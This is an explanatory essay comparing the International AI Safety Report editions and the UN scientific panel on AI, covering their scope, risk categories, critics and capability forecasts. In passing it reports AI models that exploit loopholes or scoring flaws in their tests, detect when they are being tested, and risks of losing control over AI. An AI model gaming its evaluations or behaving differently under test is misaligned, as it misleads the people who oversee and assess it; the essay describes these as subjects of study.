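# Frontier AI risk: what an international review of advanced AI needs to cover

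## What an international AI review is and how its scope is set

An international AI review is a document in which experts, at the request of governments, assess published research on what AI systems can do, what harm they may cause, and how well existing methods limit that harm. The experts judge which findings are solid and note where specialists disagree and what nobody has studied, but they run no experiments. The best-known scientific reviews of this kind come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists have assessed climate research for governments since the late 1980s.

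AI has two main international reviews. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has appeared twice, in January 2025 and February 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts, published its first report in July 2026.

Neither group recommends policy. A government that wants strict rules for AI developers and one that wants none can accept the same account of the evidence, as long as it doesn't include recommendations. The distinction between evidence and advice is sometimes unclear. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that every step towards closing the gaps it identifies "requires sustained investment in Member State capacity". It names no law or budget, but this statement is hard to read as anything except advice.

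### The basic terms

General-purpose AI means models and systems that can do many different tasks, such as writing text, making images or operating a computer. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one task or a few similar ones, like ranking search results or playing chess. The glossary of the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems of the day. A model can therefore be frontier AI one year and well behind the frontier the next without changing.

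An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal over many steps instead of answering one question and waiting for the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) describes agents as general-purpose systems that plan, act and delegate with little or no human oversight. The UN panel's definition is similar but adds that an agent uses whatever tools it has.

A capability is something an AI system can do, and how well it can do it, under specified conditions. A risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A capability leads to a risk when someone wants to misuse it (or a failure could trigger it), the harm can reach a target, and the target's protection is too weak to stop it. For example, a hospital's security staff can use a system that finds software flaws to fix flaws in the hospital's own software. The same capability becomes a risk if a criminal gets hold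 of it while the hospital still runs the flawed software. If the hospital then installs the fix, the risk falls, although the AI system is as capable as before. A test score alone therefore cannot establish how large a risk is, and some measures that reduce risk do not involve the AI model.

### From Bletchley Park to the General Assembly

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and of the European Union agreed on a joint declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, singles out the most capable general-purpose models, which could do damage through deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control. The signatories were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw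 a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also listed human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, and called all of these issues critically important. Supporters of either a narrow or a broad review can therefore cite the declaration.

The signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks, and the host commissioned a report on frontier AI to act on that promise. The summit's chair announced in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), dated 2 November, that Bengio would lead it. He was to summarise existing research within a "narrowly defined scope" and make no policy recommendations. The UK would supply the secretariat.

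The review's publication dates have followed the calendar of international AI summits from the start. Bengio's team had about six months to produce the first version, an interim report published on 17 May 2024, days before the next summit, in Seoul. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* page records that the contributors could not agree whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, or how seriously to take the possibility that humanity loses control over AI. UK ministers promised in a press release that day, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, that the full report would also draw on evidence from industry and civil society. Ninety-six experts contributed to the full report, which was published in January 2025 before a summit in Paris. The second edition preceded a summit in India.

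The United Nations moved more slowly. In 2023 the Secretary-General convened a temporary advisory body, which proposed a permanent scientific panel in its final report in 2024. Member states endorsed the idea that September in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created the panel and settled the details in a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Assembly asked for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, to be presented at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new annual meeting of governments.

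The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. According to the report's web page, the next Dialogue is in May 2027, and the panel is to deliver its second report for it.

### Who writes, who checks, and who has the last word

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 safety report, under Bengio as chair and two lead writers. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to three groups: an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, a set of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry. The writers decided which comments to adopt, so a government's nominee could object to a sentence but could not remove it. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their review is useful because they know things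 about their systems that outsiders cannot find out, but it also let the firms under assessment comment on the report before the public saw it.

Staff of the UK's AI Security Institute share the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. The UK government has agreed to keep providing this support until the participating countries settle on a long-term international home.

The UN panel's members write its report themselves. The General Assembly required them to serve in a personal capacity for three years and to disclose conflicts of interest, barred UN employees, and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied; the Secretary-General recommended 40, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026. UN officials provide logistics and support,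 but the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The members endorse the text by broad consensus, so no member has to agree with every point. The Assembly let them consult outside experts informally but prescribed no outside review of their drafts, which on paper is a lighter check than the safety report goes through.

The two reviews also share people. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. At least four more of its members have worked on the safety reports: Hoda Heidari as a writer, Balaraman Ravindran as India's nominee to the advisory panel, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf as senior advisers. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, sat on the advisory panel for the 2025 edition. None of this is improper, and the pool of qualified people is not large. But it makes agreement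 between the two reviews somewhat weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be.

The IPCC gives governments much more control. Their delegates go through its summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists in the room, and approve the wording before it is published. This makes the summary hard for governments to dismiss afterwards, but it takes time and sometimes makes the wording more cautious than the scientists wanted. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* puts an IPCC cycle at six to seven years, which it says allows extensive review of the drafts.

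A six-year cycle is too slow for AI reviews, since one ending in 2026 would have begun in 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), written while the UN resolution was still in draft, noted that the resolution's demand for timely and adaptive work would set the new panel apart from most scientific panels. The AI reviews have gained speed and independence by giving up formal government approval. Both groups of experts state that their text does not represent the views of any government, and a government that dislikes a finding is free to ignore it.

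### The evidence dilemma

AI systems change faster than anyone can study their effects, and publishing a review every year does not solve this problem. Bengio and colleagues call the result the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act on limited evidence may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage.

In 2025, several developers tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. They had no proof that the models would do so, either, and released them with additional safeguards. If the models turn out to be no real help to a novice, the companies will have spent money, and perhaps turned away some legitimate questions from biologists, unnecessarily. But the clearest proof that the models did help would have been an attack.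 Further tests can reduce the uncertainty, but they take time, and a newer model may be released before the results are ready.

The UN panel's members describe the same problem but put more emphasis on the danger of waiting. They say policymakers need evidence, but it may arrive too late to use. Bengio and colleagues give equal attention to the drawbacks of acting too early, which the panel's members at most imply. Someone who reads only the UN wording will probably be more inclined towards early action.

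### Five decisions about scope

Governments make some of the decisions about what an international AI review covers when they commission it, and the authors make the rest before they start reading and writing. Five of these decisions have a large effect on what readers believe about AI risk.

One decision is which systems to cover. Both reviews deal mainly with general-purpose AI, but where that category ends is a matter of choice. At Bletchley, the signatories counted certain narrow systems as part of the frontier if their capabilities could cause harm. The 2026 glossary limits the frontier to general-purpose AI, but the 2026 report classifies models that predict the structure of biological molecules, such as AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt them to a variety of tasks. A stricter definition would have excluded these tools, which matter for biological risk. The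 UN panel's work does not cover military AI because the General Assembly limited the panel to the non-military domain before any members were appointed.

A review's scope also depends on which harms it includes. The 2026 report covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition covered. The report argues that the evidence dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is thinnest, so a careful synthesis is most useful there, and that the UN panel would look at the broader concerns, though the panel had not yet met when the report was published. This division of labour is defensible, but it means that a harm can be left out because it is not specific to the frontier, however many people it affects. Readers therefore can't judge the size of a harm from its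 absence in the report.

Every review needs a cutoff date for evidence and a limit on how far ahead it looks. The cutoff for the 2025 report was 5 December 2024. Within weeks, OpenAI released early test results for its o3 model, which did significantly better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. The 2026 report uses evidence published before December 2025 and discusses how capabilities might develop up to 2030. A shorter horizon would have avoided some guesswork, but it would have given governments little information about systems they may have to deal with before the end of the decade.

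The standard of evidence is probably the most consequential choice in setting a review's scope. If reviewers admitted only documented harms that have already happened, they would still cover fraud with AI-generated content but would leave out a catastrophic loss of control over AI. The 2026 report uses a wider standard, accepting laboratory studies, modelling and theoretical argument for risks that may come with future capabilities, and it acknowledges that the evidence is uneven. It also goes beyond the 2023 commission, which asked for a summary of existing research "rather than producing new material", by including forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios developed with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). This seems reasonable for questions about the future, since the published literature often has no answer to summarise. However,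 a forecast made for the report does not deserve the same kind of trust as a result that other researchers have had time to challenge.

Finally, whoever sets the scope has to decide whether the review covers benefits as well as risks. Bengio acknowledges that in most applications, most of the time, AI helps the people who use it, but explains that the report does not try to assess those benefits comprehensively. The second edition takes the same approach. The General Assembly, by contrast, asked its panel to cover "opportunities, risks and impacts", and the panel's members promise a balanced analysis, though only of the most pressing matters. A review confined to risks can explain how a danger arises and what reduces it, but it cannot establish whether a given use of AI is worth having. For example, a health minister who read only the safety reports would learn a good deal about chatbots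 that give misleading advice, but almost nothing about how radiologists have used AI to detect breast cancer earlier, which the United Nations panel reports.

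## The International AI Safety Report: thirteen risks in 2025, eight in 2026

The International AI Safety Report had thirteen sections on particular risks in January 2025 and eight in February 2026. The chair, the commission and many of the contributors stayed the same, but Bengio and his co-writers decided to cover only emerging risks in the 2026 edition. The two editions show fairly clearly how such a decision affects a review. They are easy to compare because both sort their risks into the same three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

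### Intent, failure and wide deployment

The groups differ in how harm comes about. In malicious use, somebody deliberately uses AI to do harm, as when a fraudster imitates a relative's voice on the phone to get money. In a malfunction, the user means no harm but the system fails. The 2025 International AI Safety Report gives the example of people who consult a general-purpose system about a medical or legal problem and get an answer containing falsehoods. Systemic risks come from very many people and organisations using AI at the same time, and can arise even when nobody intends harm and the systems work as they should. A publisher that replaces its translators with AI puts a few people out of work. If most publishers do so within a few years, those people may find no translation jobs to move to.

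Sorting risks by cause helps governments because the remedies differ. Police work and limits on who can use a system may stop a fraudster, but they don't prevent a chatbot's unintended errors, which call for better engineering and testing. Neither approach helps the translators. With nobody to prosecute, a government would need to offer them something like retraining or unemployment insurance.

The groups overlap, though. Bengio put privacy under systemic risks in 2025, but his summary includes sensitive training data that leaks by accident (a malfunction) and criminals who use AI to infer facts about particular people (malicious use). He also listed as systemic the risk that hospitals and banks might all depend on the same few AI systems, so that one bug could disrupt them together, although the bug itself is a malfunction and only the scale of the damage is systemic. Loss of control fits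 awkwardly under malfunctions, since a system that nobody can control might be extremely competent at everything except following instructions.

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" differently from the two safety reports. The reports use the term for risks that result from wide deployment across society and the economy, while the Act uses it for large-scale harm from general-purpose models, whatever the cause. An attack with a biological weapon that an AI model helped to design would count as malicious use in the reports and could well be a systemic risk under the Act.

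### What the second edition dropped

The sections of the two editions line up as follows.

| Group | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
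| Malfunctions | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
| | Bias | none |
| | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
| | Global AI research and development divide | none |
| | Market concentration and single points of failure | none |
| | Risks to the environment | none |
| | Risks to privacy | none |
| | Risks of copyright infringement | none |
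| | none | Risks to human autonomy |

All four sections on malicious use survived under new names. The malfunctions lost bias. Five of the six systemic risks lost their sections, and only the labour market kept one. The single newcomer, human autonomy, is about people's ability to make informed choices and act on them, which heavy reliance on AI tools or on AI companions might weaken. (The 2025 risk chapter also had a section on open-weight models. It belonged to none of the three groups, because publishing a model's weights affects many risks at once, and the writers moved the subject to the chapter on risk management in 2026. It is not in the count of thirteen.)

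Bengio and colleagues list only four of the six removed subjects in the footnote that records the change. They leave out the research divide and market concentration, both of which are about who holds economic power over AI.

Malicious use accounted for four of the thirteen risk sections in 2025 and four of the eight in 2026, while systemic risks fell from six sections to two. Counting sections is a crude method, since splitting biological and chemical weapons into two sections or merging privacy with copyright would have changed the result. The page numbers in the tables of contents provide a check.

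| Group | Sections, 2025 | Sections, 2026 | Pages, 2025 | Pages, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4 (31%) | 4 (50%) | 26 (30%) | 26 (51%) |
| Malfunctions | 3 (23%) | 2 (25%) | 22 (25%) | 13 (25%) |
| Systemic risks | 6 (46%) | 2 (25%) | 39 (45%) | 12 (24%) |
| Total | 13 | 8 | 87 | 51 |

The two measures agree closely. Malicious use has as many pages in 2026 as it had in 2025, and its share rose from under a third to a half only because the other risks got fewer pages. The six sections that disappeared had filled 38 of the 87 pages in 2025. One of them, on the environment, was the longest of the thirteen at 11 pages, one more than loss of control.

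These figures show which risks the report emphasized, not how large the risks are. Dropping the section on copyright did not make cyberattacks more dangerous, and if the 2026 report had kept all thirteen sections and added human autonomy, the share of malicious use would have fallen slightly, to four of fourteen. A subject also gets one heading whether it could involve mass casualties or mostly involves wrong answers. A reader who assumed that each danger got space in proportion to its size would have concluded in 2025 that the largest problem with AI was its diffuse effect on society, and in 2026 that it was criminals and hostile states.

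A subject without its own section can still come up elsewhere in the report. Bengio and colleagues mention in 2026 that AI systems do worse in languages that are rare in their training data, which is close to the subject of bias. They also report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, against probably less than a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures overlap with the old section on the research divide, although that section was about which countries develop AI rather than which use it. Such remarks are a poor substitute for a section, where the writers would have had to weigh the evidence and identify what is still unknown.

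The press release for the second edition narrowed the selection further. Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) has six highlights. Three concern particular harms (deepfakes, biological misuse and cyberattacks), and all three are malicious use. None covers jobs or human autonomy, the two systemic risks that remained. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) said that the new edition covered AI's impact on the environment. The journalist may have had the first edition in mind, or a passing remark in the second, but either way the change of scope was easy to miss, even for someone writing about the report.

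### Do the stated reasons fit the list?

Bengio says the narrowing followed "extensive consultation". The two stated reasons for a narrower report, greater uncertainty at the frontier and the UN panel's broader remit, are sensible, but they do not fully explain the choice of which eight subjects to keep and which six to drop.

How well a harm was understood does not explain which sections were dropped. The 2025 edition listed scams, non-consensual intimate imagery, unreliable outputs, biased outputs and privacy violations among the harms that were already well established. The second edition dropped the sections on bias and privacy but still covers scams, intimate imagery and unreliable outputs, even though Bengio and colleagues say the evidence of harm from AI-generated media is now robust. It also dropped the section on copyright, which was still very uncertain in 2025, with lawsuits under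 way and rules that differed between countries.

Closeness to the frontier does not separate the two lists cleanly either. An AI companion can make a lonely user lonelier without running on the most capable model available. The research divide, by contrast, exists largely because frontier models are so expensive. Bengio traced it in 2025 to unequal access to the computing power needed to develop them, and according to the 2026 edition, building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Companions become more engaging and more workers become replaceable as capabilities improve, which is a fair reason to tie both risks to the frontier. Much the same reasoning would also support restoring energy use to the list, since it grows with the computing power that developers use to build better models.

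The second reason depended on the UN panel. Its broad mandate was known, but its members' terms began only on 12 February 2026, according to the United Nations, nine days after the second edition came out. Nobody could know then which subjects the panel would cover or how thoroughly. Until the panel's first report in July, a government that wanted an assessment of AI's energy use from either review had to use the 2025 edition.

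The narrowing probably also had a practical reason, though the report does not give it. Bengio's team had started to publish interim updates between editions. *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) explained that a single yearly publication could not keep pace, and that the update would focus on areas with especially large changes. For risks, these were biology, cybersecurity and the oversight of AI systems. A team that revises its work every few months can keep eight subjects current more easily than a longer list, and the frontier subjects go out of date soonest.

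Two papers from 2025 bear on the choice, although both appeared before the second edition. *AI Safety for Everyone* reviews the peer-reviewed literature on AI safety and finds that researchers work on a wide range of risks over the whole life of an AI system. It rejects the idea that AI safety is mainly about threats to human existence from advanced AI. The review is therefore evidence that the narrower edition covers selected parts of the field rather than a representative sample of it.

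The other paper, *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), is more philosophical. It compares two imagined research communities, one that tries to prevent any harm from AI and one that at first cares only about future catastrophes. It argues that the second community would do worse, possibly even at preventing catastrophes, because small and large risks have a good deal in common and researchers with broader social expertise may have ideas that help with both. For example, a model that picks up a prejudice from its training data and a model that learns to exploit loopholes in its tests have both acquired behaviour that their developers did not want, and a method for detecting one might help with the other.

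This argument only partly applies to the 2026 edition, which also covers risks well short of catastrophe, including fraud, unreliable answers and effects on jobs for young workers. But the argument does identify a drawback of the narrower scope that the report does not discuss. The report presents the narrowing as a division of labour between two reviews, which works well only if studying one review's subjects adds little to the understanding of the other's.

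### Concentration of power

On the day the second edition came out, Bengio said in an interview with Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that he worried companies could use AI to create or protect monopolies, and politicians could use it to strengthen their hold on power against their opponents. He said "the media and people in general" give AI safety issues like these less attention than they deserve.

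The 2026 edition of Bengio's own report has no section on concentration of power. The 2025 edition had one on market concentration, but his summary of it is mainly about shared failures, such as a bug that hits hospitals and banks at the same time. Neither edition has a section on politicians using AI to entrench themselves. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, nevertheless writes in his foreword to the 2026 edition that it reviews AI's wider impacts on concentration of power, as well as on labour markets and human autonomy, which do have sections.

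It would be unfair to call this hypocrisy, because Bengio was talking about the press and the public, and he may have wanted more on power than the rest of the writing team, who shared discretion over the content. There is also a reasonable argument for leaving the subject out, since the evidence that AI has helped anyone seize or keep political power may be too thin to synthesise. But the International AI Safety Report says it concentrates on emerging risks because the evidence on them is thin, and it accepts theoretical analysis and modelling for loss of control. By that standard, concentration of power looks like a strong candidate for inclusion.

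### The missing American nominee

The advisory panel for the 2025 edition had nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The American was Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. The official list of Bengio's panel, in the version of 4 July 2025, still has an American on it, by then Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department. The 2026 edition names the same countries as the 2025 edition except for the United States. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, accordingly give the number of nominating nations as 29. (The phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations", which appears throughout the report, is still correct, because 29 countries and three organisations make 32.)

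Bengio confirmed when the report came out that the United States had declined to back it, although American officials had commented on earlier drafts. The Department of Commerce did not answer a request for comment, and it is not known whether the United States objected to something in the text or simply wanted less to do with international agreements. Some circumstantial evidence supports the second explanation, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization only weeks before.

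The United States' withdrawal probably had little effect on the content, since the nominees had no power over the text. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other American universities were among the writers, and the large American developers still reviewed the draft. The political loss is larger, because having governments nominate advisers is meant to make it harder for them to dismiss the result later. The United States was the only government to withdraw, and it has legal authority over most of the leading AI developers.

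### Models, and the organisations that use them

A more basic criticism is that Bengio's team studies AI models, whereas harm arises in the organisations and situations in which people use them. This criticism would apply however many sections the review had.

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, made this case within about a week of the first edition. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) starts from system safety, an engineering discipline that studies accidents in systems controlled by software. The discipline's best-known figure is the engineer Nancy Leveson, and its central claim is that safety is a property of a whole system. That system includes the software, the operators, their instructions and training, the managers who set their targets, and the surroundings they all work in. Reliability is different, because an engineer can measure it for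 a single component.

Dobbe thinks that Bengio's team confuses reliability with safety. A facial recognition system can be almost perfectly accurate and still do grave harm if the people who run it want to persecute a minority, so a reliable component does not make a system safe. Flying can also be safe even though AI weather models are sometimes wrong, because crews get updated measurements and pilots have trained for unexpected weather. If Dobbe is right, a lower rate of false answers from a chatbot is good news, but the safety of a hospital that uses it also depends on whether a pharmacist checks the doses it suggests and has time to do so.

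Dobbe finds the same problem in the 2025 glossary. It defines a system as one or more models combined with components such as a user interface or a content filter, which leaves out the user. It defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that leaving the user out of the definition of a system also obscures some remedies, such as training requirements for staff, changes in working procedures, or a ban on using the system for a certain purpose.

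Dobbe also criticizes the three-group classification. Bengio describes malfunctions as a cause of unintended harm, meaning harm that users don't intend. But once developers know that their systems invent legal precedents, they can foresee that it will happen again, even if it surprises the lawyer who relies on the system. Calling the harm unintended can shift responsibility onto the person least able to prevent it. Dobbe also observes that Bengio's team does not discuss how complete its list of risks is or explain how it chose them. This complaint was minor in 2025, but it matters more now that a revision has removed six of the thirteen risks.

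He concludes that general-purpose models are so flexible, and their inner workings so obscure, that nobody can specify in advance what they should and should not do in every setting. He calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron and suggests that hospitals, power grids and other safety-critical operations may often do better with simpler, purpose-built software.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, hold a related view for different reasons. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. It distinguishes inventing a method from using it in products, and both from the slow process in which organisations rebuild their work around those products. Tests of models measure progress at the first stage, but the effects on society depend mostly on the last, where laws, habits and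 the harm mistakes can do slow change, especially in safety-critical work.

They therefore think much of the defence against misuse has to come from outside the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so training a model to refuse will not do much to stop fraudulent emails. Spam filters and browser warnings can do more. They also argue that if AI is a normal technology, entrenched bias, inequality, job losses in particular occupations and the concentration of power matter more than the catastrophic risks. On that view, the 2026 edition moved in the wrong direction by removing several of the most important subjects.

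Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with people who worry more about the frontier mainly over how fast AI is being adopted. Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, with at least 700 million people using leading systems every week. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that such figures include people who only occasionally ask a chatbot a question, and that reorganising a hospital or a law firm around AI takes far longer. Both can be true. The number of users matters most for subjects like AI companions, which require only a phone, while the pace of reorganisation matters most for jobs.

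Bengio's team has a good reply to part of this. Nobody can review every hospital, bank and office that uses AI, but thousands of them use the same few models, so evidence about those models is relevant to all of them. Some risks also have no organisation around them that could make the system safe. An airline controls its pilots, its procedures and its software. If someone downloads an open-weight model to plan an attack, there is no employer or supervisor whose procedures could be improved, and what the model can do becomes a large part of the question. (Dobbe could respond that this is a reason not to release such models, but that already concedes that their capabilities need study.)

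The critics also contributed to the report. Kapoor was a member of the writing group for both editions, and Narayanan was a senior adviser to both. Ali (2025), in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, reported their research centre's involvement in the first. Dobbe is listed as an informal reviewer of the second, and one of its core writers, Shalaleh Rismani, had written a paper with him on how to analyse hazards in AI systems as a whole. Under the published principles for Bengio's panel, writers should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and may note dissent in the text. The critics' involvement does not mean that they endorse the result, and both editions carry a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor.

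Some of the criticism seems to have influenced the second edition, which at least moved in the same direction. The 2025 edition had already acknowledged system safety at the start of a chapter called "Technical approaches to risk management". In 2026 the chapter is called "Risk management". It opens with technical and institutional challenges and ends with a new section on how society can absorb and recover from harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also stresses that tests before release tend to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's views.

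The risk chapter, however, dropped its sections on six subjects, including bias and privacy. A system-safety analysis would have had a lot to contribute on both, because whether a biased model does damage depends heavily on what a bank or an employer does with its output, and privacy depends on who stores the data and who can see it.

A third edition could bring some of them back, especially now that the UN panel's work is available. As of early October 2026, Bengio's team does not appear to have published a scope for one.

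## Capabilities: the 2026 report's outlook compared with what followed

A review of AI risk needs a chapter on capabilities because most later judgements depend on it. For example, an estimate of how much AI could help a criminal soon becomes useless if it is based on a wrong forecast of what next year's systems can do. The chapter has to explain how developers build AI systems, what these systems do now, where they fail, and how far they might get in the years ahead. The 2026 safety report covers all of this in its first chapter, using evidence published before December 2025. A year later, we can check part of its outlook. AI systems have improved much faster on tests than the report projected, but they do considerably worse on real research work than their test results suggest.

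### How developers build a system

Developers start with pre-training, in which a neural network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. An algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections (its weights) whenever the network makes a mistake. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so developers can reward the model automatically and a very large number of times.

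The result is a model, such as GPT-5. Developers turn it into a system, such as ChatGPT, by adding an interface, content filters and web access. If they also add tools and software that let the model plan and act over many steps, they have an agent.

Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from "reasoning" systems, which work through intermediate steps before answering. These systems do better when given more computing power per question. A test result therefore depends partly on how much computing power the tester used, and a system may be able to do more than its developer's tests showed.

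The computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Bengio and colleagues give two figures for how much it could grow by 2030, 125-fold and roughly 3,000-fold. Fivefold annual growth reaches 125-fold in three years and about 3,000-fold in five, so the two figures probably start from different years. Bengio and colleagues expect chips and energy to suffice until about 2030 but are less sure about money. A leading training run already costs about $500 million in computing power, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion.

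### Uneven performance and the evaluation gap

AI capabilities are "jagged", meaning that a system can excel at a hard task and fail at one that looks easier. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Leading systems still had trouble counting objects in a picture, and a pop-up advertisement could disrupt an agent using a website. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia.

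Training explains some of this. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, found that capability gains had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where correctness is harder to check. It is also harder to build tests for such tasks, so benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) tend to cover the work that developers find easiest to train for.

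This contributes to the evaluation gap, the difference between how a system performs in tests and how it behaves in real use. Some models were trained on the test questions and can reproduce memorized answers. Others can detect that they are being tested. Scores can mislead even without these problems, because a benchmark usually states the task clearly and supplies everything needed to solve it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an agent wrote working code that needed a lot of human effort before it could be used in a real project. In another study, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by 19% on complex tasks, although the programmers believed the tools had made them faster.

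### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). This measure expresses an AI system's ability in human working time, which means more to most readers than a benchmark percentage.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled people to complete self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the average time of their successful attempts is used as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR's staff look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. They then fit a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

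In simplified form, the curve is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, H is the 50% time horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, P is one half. For P to be 80%, (t/H)^k has to be one quarter, so the 80% horizon is H divided by 4^(1/k). Bengio and colleagues give the best systems of 2025 a 50% horizon of just over two hours and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which implies a k of a little over 0.8. Both figures describe the same system in the same test. The 80% figure is lower because the system reaches that success rate only on much shorter tasks.

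Even an 80% success rate is probably too low for many professional uses. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of a given length, and the odds on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who were new to the task, and an employee who already knew the project would often be quicker. The tasks are also mostly about software.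 METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other fields, including self-driving and computer use, but very different horizons.

Equal multiples on this scale also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

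### Four scenarios and some forecasts

For the years to 2030, the 2026 report uses four scenarios that the OECD developed.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can work with a computer and the web but are poor at learning new skills | Antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s |
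| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, though robots mostly still lag behind | DNA sequencing, which improved at an increasing rate from 2000 to 2020 |

In the first two scenarios, current methods run into limits or investors lose patience. In the third, larger training runs and better methods keep producing gains. The fourth adds major breakthroughs and AI systems that do a growing share of AI research.

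Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and attach no probabilities. A government can use such a list to check whether its plans would work in very different futures. The list is a weak prediction, because a range from stagnation to superhuman ability excludes very little. Developments in 2026 count against the first scenario, in which progress stops soon after 2025, but they don't settle which of the other three is right.

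The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects probability estimates from specialists and from generalists with good track records, supplied more precise predictions. Its experts' median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. They gave even odds that AI models would correctly answer at least 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath by 2027, and at least 75% by 2030. GPT-5 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems written by mathematicians.

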